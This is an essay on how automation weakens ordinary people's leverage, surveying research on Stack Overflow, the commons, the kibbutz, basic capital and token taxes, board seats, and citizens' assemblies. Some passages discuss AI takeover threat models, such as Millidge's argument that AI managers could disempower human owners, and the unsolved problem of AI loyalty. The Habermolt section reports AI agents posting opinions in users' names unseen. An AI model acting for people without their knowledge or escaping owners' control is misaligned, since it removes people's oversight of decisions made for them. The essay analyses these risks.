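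Easy questions have declined most. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade a sample of questions by difficulty. The share graded advanced rose from 15% before ChatGPT to 53.8% three years later. They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but if these shares hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell by almost 90%, from roughly 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

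The archive grew because programmers needed each other, and it stopped growing once they could ask a machine. Most people who asked a question wanted an answer and weren't trying to build an archive, so the decline in contributions doesn't show a collapse in generosity. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) examined people who mainly asked questions but sometimes answered them too. Among these users, 4,506 stopped answering after ChatGPT's release and only 611 started. The 2,802 who continued gave an average of 2.75 answers each, compared with 2.77 before. Many people leave any website over time, so ChatGPT can't account for all of the 4,506.

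This affects people's leverage as well as their skill. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, when a programmer solves a problem with a private chatbot, the conversation belongs to the company that runs it. Anyone could reuse what people wrote on Stack Overflow, even to build a competing system.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

Communities where people come for company as well as facts have lasted better. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that questions fell on Stack Overflow but posts did not fall in Reddit's programming groups, and attributed the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 Reddit advice groups, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby groups, and could rule out any fall in advice-seeking larger than 3.4%. Detection software found too little AI-written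 text to hide even the smallest drop that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit. However, both comparisons end by May 2023, when far fewer people used AI.

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. In "The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System" (2013), Aaron Halfaker and colleagues traced the fall largely to well-meaning newcomers who left after their first edits were rejected. Experienced editors often rejected these edits using semi-automated tools designed to catch vandalism. The tools protected the encyclopedia but drove away some people who might have maintained it later.

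ChatGPT seems to have affected Wikipedia less than Stack Overflow. In "Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT" (2025), Liang Lyu and colleagues compared articles that were similar to what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that weren't. Among new, popular articles, the more similar ones had larger declines in editing and reading. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because software was collecting its pages. Many editors start as readers who notice a mistake, so the loss of readers may eventually reduce the number of editors.

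### Visible effort and being needed

People often work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1979 experiment, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones, so that they couldn't tell who else was shouting. Students who believed they were shouting with one other person made 82% as much noise as they did alone, and those who believed they were in a group of six made 74%.

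Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing in 1993. Loafing was weaker or absent when others could tell how much each person had done, when people found the task meaningful or valued the group, and when their part didn't duplicate someone else's. Some people worked harder in a group than alone because they expected the others to do badly. Karau and Williams concluded that people make an effort when they expect it to affect something they care about. If a machine can do everyone's part, people still care about the same things but no longer expect their effort to affect them.

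In "Lean back or lean in?" (2023), Dietlind Cymek and colleagues tested whether people loaf when they work with a robot. They asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects, and told half of them that a robot had already checked the boards. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups looked at about as much of each board for about as long.

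This may be automation complacency more than loafing. Either way, managers couldn't have detected the problem by timing people. They could have detected it by planting defects and telling people how many they had caught, but that makes effort visible without making it more necessary.

### Irrigation in the Philippines

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and canals. Many economists had assumed that such people would ruin what they shared unless the state or a private owner took over. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed for generations without either, and identified eight features they tended to have in common:

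- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to what people put in
- a say in changing the rules for most of those affected by them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users organise themselves
- for large systems, several layers of organisation, from the single canal to the whole river

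One of her cases was the zanjeras, farmers' irrigation societies in the northern Philippines. Several societies shared a dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and stones that floods could destroy more than once a year, and they had to rebuild it by hand each time. Each share in a society gave a farmer a vote and a duty to supply labour and materials. Members recorded who turned up and fined those who didn't. In some societies, the officers received land at the far end of the canal as payment, so their crops failed if the water didn't get that far.

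Ostrom mostly chose places where cooperation had lasted, so her cases can't show how often communities with the same features failed. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for her principles, though most of the studies only compared existing communities. Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) reported a stronger test of one principle. Researchers in six countries randomly chose communities to monitor a shared forest or water source and found modest improvements on average.

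Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) connected this research with the laboratory games by having members of 49 forest groups in Ethiopia play a public-goods game and then examining their forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because these people spent more time on patrol. They could be stricter than players in a laboratory because the forest was theirs and they would still be neighbours the following year.

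### The kibbutz

For most of the twentieth century, members of Israel's kibbutzim shared their income equally, whatever job they did. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky found that members shirked much less than simple theory would predict. They lived and worked close together, so everyone knew who was lazy. Many believed in equality, and newcomers usually had to complete a trial period before members voted on whether to admit them.

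Gossip alone might not have been enough to keep kibbutz members contributing. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports a public-goods game with 40 rounds, many more than usual, in which letting players express disapproval did less to sustain giving than letting them fine each other. But kibbutz members depended on each other for work, housing and friendship, so their neighbours' disapproval could hurt them far more than a stranger's would in a laboratory.

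In the kibbutzim, members leaving was a bigger problem for equal sharing than laziness. An engineer who could earn much more in Tel Aviv had a reason to leave, and Abramitzky found in census records that educated and skilled members were the most likely to go. Members who left usually gave up their claim on the kibbutz's property, which kept some from leaving. After a financial crisis in the late 1980s made many kibbutzim poorer, members had less to lose by leaving, and most kibbutzim later began to pay higher earners more. Those that had kept more of their wealth tended to stay more equal.

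Equal pay had also affected young people. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy (2014) compared pupils in kibbutzim that moved away from equal pay early with pupils in those that did so later. Once earnings depended on skill, pupils did better in their final school exams, especially those whose parents had less education. The improvement was modest, which suggests that most pupils had already been studying for other reasons.

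A caretaker structure would have two advantages over a kibbutz. No outside employers would compete for its engineers, and it might be rich enough to pay everyone equally without strain. But a country can't vote on whom to admit, because most people are born there. Neighbours would also have little reason to disapprove of someone who did nothing if nobody had to work harder as a result.

### When payment and fines backfire

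Rewards and penalties can change what people think they are doing. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described the best-known case in "A Fine is a Price" (2000). Some parents at ten Israeli day-care centres picked up their children late, so six of the centres began charging a small fine. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

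Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked 262 people in Gothenburg to take a health examination to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed when there was no payment, but only 30% agreed when offered about $7. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed. Men showed no significant change.

Research on blood donation doesn't support a general rule that paying people makes them less willing to help. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported in *Science* in 2013 that, of 19 rewards researchers had tested on real blood donors, 18 increased donations. Many were gift cards, T-shirts or days off, which may feel more like thanks than wages. Another 2013 review, by Claudia Niza and colleagues, found that financial incentives neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced donations.

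The Israeli fine was also small, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students could lose most of a round's earnings and gave much more as a result. The students were punished by the people they had let down, while the parents paid a fee to the day-care centre. Self-determination theory would predict that rewards do the most harm when people feel controlled by them.

A participation income could increase or reduce volunteering. If officials paid people by the hour to visit the elderly, some who now visit out of kindness might feel less generous and stop, while others could afford to start. Recognition without money seems less risky. Jana Gallus (2017) gave an award with no money attached to randomly chosen newcomers to the German Wikipedia, and about 20% more of them than of other newcomers were still editing the next month. Recipients learned from the award that experienced editors had noticed their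 work, but it may have helped partly because the encyclopedia still needed that work.

### When nobody's effort is needed

An irrigation study from Nepal comes closest to showing what happens when a technical improvement makes people's help unnecessary. Farmers near the head of a canal can take as much water as they like and leave little for those at the tail. But where the dam is a heap of stones and branches, they need the tail farmers' labour to rebuild it, so they have a reason to share. In "Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons" (1993), Ostrom and Roy Gardner found that, across more than a hundred systems, water reached the tail less reliably where the canal had a permanent dam.

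The concrete dams worked better, but they removed the leverage of farmers at the tail end of the canal. Engineers may also have built permanent dams where water was already harder to share, so the dams may not explain all of the difference in how evenly farmers shared it. Ostrom and Gardner also found that farmers shared water more evenly where they ran the system themselves, so the loss of leverage made sharing harder but not impossible.

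Several other things support cooperation whether or not the work is necessary. People can still talk to each other, make their own rules, and see what their neighbours do. But penalties for idleness would be hard to justify. In the machine version of the game, once the machine supplies 80, a player who keeps her tokens leaves the group better off than one who gives them, so people would have no reason to be angry at free riders.

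People would also still want company and support from each other. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research in which people rated the same supportive message as less helpful once they knew an AI had written it. People could therefore keep their friendships, choirs and support groups even if machines became very capable, although tastes might change among those who grew up with AI companions. These activities would keep people busy and connected but give them little leverage over whoever ran the power stations.

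A community could also limit the machine so that people's work stayed necessary, but it would give up more by doing so as the machine improved. In the game, four people who switch off a machine that supplies 80 and do all the work themselves get 32 each instead of 52. If the machine supplies 240, they get 32 each instead of 76. Someone would keep proposing to switch it back on, and a neighbouring community that had never switched off its own machine would be much richer.

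Practising for a breakdown is a more honest reason to work, because nobody has to pretend that the machine can't do the job. But it is a weak reason for everybody to take part. If the machine that supplies 240 failed one year in ten, people who had kept in practice would get 32 in that year instead of 20, an average gain of 1.2 a year. If they practised by contributing everything every year, each would lose 16 in every year that the machine worked. The case for practising is much stronger if the good is drinking water, because even one year without it would be a catastrophe, but only a small trained group would need to practise.

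## Ownership and decision rights as ways to keep people in charge

Farmers at the tail of a Nepalese canal lost bargaining power when a concrete dam made their labour unnecessary. An enforceable right to a share of the water might have protected them. Several proposals for an automated economy would likewise give people property or powers that don't depend on anyone needing their work. The test for each proposal is whether people could still use that property or those powers if their labour had no market value.

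### Shares, funds and taxes

Universal basic capital would make everyone a part-owner of the machines, whereas a basic income would only pay people some of the income from them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares universal basic capital with a range of taxes. In one version of universal basic capital, large companies must transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which issues equal shares to everyone.

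Suppose machines earn 1,000 a year for each person in a country, and a few families own them all. A 30% tax on those earnings would pay everyone 300, and so would a law that gave the public 30% of the shares. But if the families later persuaded the government to halve the tax, the payment would fall to 150. To cut it that much under the share scheme, they would have to take back half the public's shares. Growiec and colleagues also expect, though they call this speculative, that owners would hide or move more capital under a tax.

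In one model, AI software becomes abundant because companies can copy it cheaply. Once AI can do all essential work, computers and robots are the scarce resource, and their owners receive nearly all income. From then on, only policies that target those owners or their income do much to reduce inequality. The model gives no dates or amounts, and this result assumes that AI stays under human control.

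*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes and that companies charge for. A company would owe a percentage of each bill to the country where the customer is, so countries with no AI companies of their own would collect revenue too.

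The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count. If the company couldn't, officials would charge an average rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods still need to be worked out, and that a firm could avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers. The United States could also threaten tariffs, as it did over European taxes on digital services.

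They would tax only final consumers' use of AI, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would apparently owe nothing, because it would be buying tokens as a business, while someone who paid a chatbot to plan a holiday would be taxed. Growiec and colleagues expect the revenue to matter less over time, as the share of income that goes to AI software shrinks.

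A public fund could hold the shares on everyone's behalf. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* that companies that receive major public grants, computing or contracts give the fund 1 to 5% of their equity. The fund would also receive part of a tax on automated production. It would pay a dividend to all citizens and support displaced workers, education and public services. Nobody has tried this design, and the tax would require estimating how much of each task's value came from a person, an AI system or a robot.

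| | Who pays | Who holds title to the shares | How a later government could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | Owners of machines | The existing owners | Cut the tax or the payment in a budget |
| Token tax | AI companies, and probably their customers through higher prices | The existing owners | Repeal the tax |
| Public fund | Companies that hand over shares, or taxpayers if the state buys them | The state or its fund | Keep the dividends, sell the shares or spend the money |
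| Individual basic capital | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink | Each citizen | Take over the accounts, if the courts allow it |

None of these is safe from a determined government. Alaska cut its dividend even though nearly every voter received it. Individual title offers more protection, but Argentina moved private pension accounts into the state system in 2008, and Hungary pressed nearly all of its savers into moving theirs soon afterwards. Irwin and colleagues want a token tax in place before governments lose their reason to care about citizens, as they may in a rentier state. Acting early would make the tax easier to pass, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could still repeal it.

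People can also lose their shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that later failed, and ownership quickly became concentrated. Growiec and colleagues therefore think individual holdings should not be transferable. This would keep ownership spread out, but it would also prevent unhappy small shareholders from selling, which is their usual remedy.

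### A stake without a say

A decision right is an enforceable power to decide something, whereas people who are only consulted can be ignored. Owning shares doesn't guarantee a decision right. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but it got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which gave the president a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad, though the government had not bought a stake in the company's profits.

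A public fund that owned 5% of an AI company would receive 5% of any dividends but could be outvoted every time. If it held a majority, someone would still have to decide how to vote, and a minister who appointed the fund's managers would gain most of the power. The fund could pass its votes on to citizens, but individual shareholders in American companies typically vote only about 30% of their shares.

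In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could lose control even if they began by owning everything. Millidge compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully.

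Factories and railways earned far more than land, and most were built by newcomers rather than landed aristocrats. Aristocrats could not buy a small share of every new business, because many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Today's index funds miss most start-ups for similar reasons. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to keep some of what they earn, because the humans who own the capital they use won't know enough to charge its full value.

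Even small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have about half of their original share after 69 rounds. If they lose 50% each time, they have less than 1% of it after seven. Millidge thinks established owners probably capture less than half of the value in a fast-changing economy, and faster growth means more rounds in a lifetime. People could become much richer while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

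This arithmetic assumes that nothing flows back to the original owners. If the public received only a one-off gift of shares in today's companies, its stake could shrink in this way, but a law requiring every large new company to contribute shares would renew that stake in each round. The law would work only as long as people could enforce it against those new companies.

Millidge's last argument applies even without leaks. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do and pay it much closer attention, so in practice they make most of the decisions. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow. Millidge proposes avoiding AI systems that can copy themselves, support themselves and pursue long-term goals without human oversight.

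On LessWrong, one reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich. Others replied that this counts only the families that kept their land, and that most of the old landowning class is gone. In any case, the surviving heirs are rich but not in charge, which is close to what Millidge predicts for everyone.

Another reader made the better objection that if AI systems were reliably loyal to their owners, people would be like aristocrats whose industrialists and workers were all devoted to enriching them. Owners would have little trouble with managers and could keep most of their share. But making AI systems reliably loyal is still an unsolved technical problem, and loyalty to "the owners" could in practice mean loyalty to the executives who write the system's instructions. A citizen with one share among 300 million would have little influence over those instructions.

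*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that wealth will become more important, nearly the opposite of Millidge's conclusion. If so, its initial distribution would matter more too. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, which would freeze inequality at its starting level. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell points to evidence that large fortunes have grown faster because their owners can hire better managers and make investments that small savers can't. In either case, a small universal stake would not catch up with larger fortunes.

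Another LessWrong reader raised a more basic doubt about why a very powerful AI would respect human property at all. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which people and AIs share power and both benefit. But people who had lost their leverage would have no way to insist on that arrangement.

### Seats on the board

In Germany, employees have a decision right without owning shares. In companies with more than 500 staff, they elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties.

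In "Labor in the Boardroom" (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects of these board seats. Until August 1994, most stock corporations, even small ones, had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep the seats. This let the researchers compare companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after.

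Companies with workers on their boards invested more and outsourced less. Economists had often predicted that investment would fall if workers had more power, because workers might claim the profits from a new machine. But the companies did not pay higher wages for similar workers, and a larger share of their income went to capital. The board seats had no clear effect on profits. Workers seem to have had some influence over how the company produced things, but a third of the votes was not enough to control the company. The study provides little evidence about the largest companies, where workers have half the seats.

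This right would do little in a caretaker structure, because people hold it as employees. A company that automated down to 400 staff would generally fall below the legal threshold, and one with no staff would have nobody to elect. For the seats to survive automation, they would have to belong to people who depend on the company in some other way, such as its customers or the residents of a town.

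### Steering AI towards workers

Another proposal is to keep labour valuable, so that people keep the leverage it gives them and don't need a substitute. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides an untrained person through every step, so airlines no longer need expert mechanics. Another, which fits the pro-worker definition, suggests tests and possible repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then handle harder problems.

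They divide new technologies into five kinds and consider only the kind that creates new tasks for people unambiguously good for workers. One of their real examples is a simple tool that a Chinese delivery platform added to convert speech to text and back, so that workers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These workers had been receiving worse reviews, and the tool closed the gap.

Companies under competition may have little reason to choose such tools. If one airline keeps its expert mechanics and a rival safely replaces them at half the cost, the first may have to follow or lose passengers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that managers may also automate to weaken workers' bargaining position, even if the company produces less overall, because shareholders can gain a larger share of the output.

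The three economists therefore rely on policy more than goodwill. The US government pays for 43% of health care and 92% of primary and secondary schooling, so it could favour tools that support nurses and teachers. They would also change the tax code. In 2020 Acemoglu and two co-authors estimated the effective American tax rate at roughly 25 to 33% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. Equal rates would remove one reason to automate but would not protect a worker whom a machine could replace at a tenth of the cost.

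AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that a plan from Washington can't direct. The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone could identify the right tools. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets more people do a mechanic's job expands their abilities but may lower the pay of existing mechanics, much as mass schooling made literacy less of an advantage. He also thinks the proposed policies aren't clearly connected to a specific market failure. The managers' motive for automating does look like a market failure, but several of the policies, such as building AI expertise in government, do little about it.

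Pro-worker AI aims to stop labour from losing its market value, so it wouldn't work once that value was gone. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson doubt that AI that exceeds all human abilities is close, and they expect AI to need human experts because it is too unreliable to act alone in most important work. It may not stay that unreliable, since Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Steering AI could still delay the loss of labour's value, and people would be in a much better position to demand shares or decision rights while employers and governments needed them.

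### Budgets and assemblies

Some rights belong to people because they live in a place. In 1989 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began to let residents help decide how to spend its investment budget, whether or not they had a job or owned property. They met in their neighbourhoods, ranked projects such as sewers and paved roads, and elected delegates who worked out a city-wide plan. The process gave extra weight to poorer districts.

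More than a hundred Brazilian cities adopted some form of participatory budgeting. Sónia Gonçalves (2014) compared cities over time and found that those using it spent a larger share of their budgets on health and sanitation. Infant deaths in those cities also fell by about one to two per thousand. The cities chose to adopt it, so other policies of the same mayors may explain part of the improvement.

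Porto Alegre's residents decided how to spend city money for years, but they never had a secure right to do so. The mayor sent their plan to the city council as a political commitment, and the city suspended the process in 2017. Michael Touchton, Brian Wampler and Tiago Peixoto (2021) found that Brazilian cities with participatory programmes tended to collect more local tax. If people pay taxes more willingly when they help decide how the money is spent, a mayor has a reason to keep listening to them. The mayor would not have that reason if the city's income came from machines.

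A citizens' assembly is a small group, chosen partly by lottery, that hears evidence and makes recommendations. Few people accept the invitation. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and had fewer than 2,000 volunteers, or about 6%. The organisers chose 110 of them to match the population on traits including age, education, region and concern about climate change, but they couldn't match people's willingness to spend several weekends discussing policy. People without jobs might have more time for this, though recipients in the OpenResearch cash trial did not become more politically active.

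In 2020 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, examined nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies, but it could find out what happened to the recommendations of only 55. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases, and none in about one in nine. The overall rate is probably lower, since governments have more reason to publicise the advice they followed. Many of the recommendations concerned local plans and services, so these figures don't show how many became law.

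President Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries. The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many others. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known success. It recommended changing the constitution, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But the assembly could only advise, and parliament chose to hold the vote. British Columbia came closer to giving an assembly a decision right in 2004, because the government had promised to hold a referendum on any new voting system the assembly proposed. Nearly 58% of voters supported the proposal in 2005, short of the 60% the government had required.

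A stronger design would make power lapse unless people renewed it. After 1689 the English king could not legally keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, which Parliament usually gave for only about a year at a time. Whoever ran the machines could likewise need a citizens' assembly to renew their authority, while payments to the public continued during any dispute. People could use this right without having jobs. But Parliament also controlled the taxes that paid the soldiers, so the king had a practical reason to obey. An assembly would need courts, officials and technicians willing to enforce its refusal, or machines that stopped taking the operator's orders once the authority lapsed.

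### AI as mediator and as representative

Public deliberation takes a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys, which took 20 years and led to rules that doctors and patient groups praised. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask whether AI could speed up such discussions without excluding people or favouring some over others.

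In a 2024 experiment with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people in small groups wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined these predictions to choose the top statements, which the participants then ranked themselves. They criticised the winner and ranked the machine's revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

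*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 people, all in the United Kingdom, took part in a study of AI mediation. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements gave minority opinions roughly proportionate weight, and its revised statements gave them more than proportionate weight. The researchers replicated the main findings with a representative sample.

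The machine helped people agree on a statement, but nobody had to act on it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the critic Volpe's objection that a system built to produce agreement may work against deliberation. If a town's residents disagree with their water company, a statement everyone can accept may leave out the most important complaint.

Real consultations have used similar tools since then. In early 2025 about 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on nearly 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and AI software from Google summarised them. Local leaders could use the results in a long-term plan but did not have to. But in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it. A town that relied on AI mediators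 might therefore hear less from people who distrust them.

Mediation still requires people to read, write and come back. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that burden with a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions without telling her, write an opinion in her name and rank possible group statements. She can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points out something she may want to check.

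Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote unsupervised were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 means almost identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the agent's opinions more distinctive.

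These results come from a small experimental site, and only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview. Some users may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, and they had little reason to check it when no real decision depended on it. But a correction changed only what the agent would write in future and left its opinions in similar past discussions as they were. Users would have to find and fix those themselves, and the work would grow as their agents wrote more.

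AI mediators and AI representatives both pass the test in one sense, because people without jobs could use them. A mediator leaves people to form and defend their own opinions, so they keep some practice at governing. With representatives, a whole population could appear to take part in thousands of decisions while hardly anyone knew what was being decided. A government could let agents read proposals and draft opinions but count only the votes that people cast themselves. People would then have to find time for politics again, which the agents were supposed to make unnecessary.
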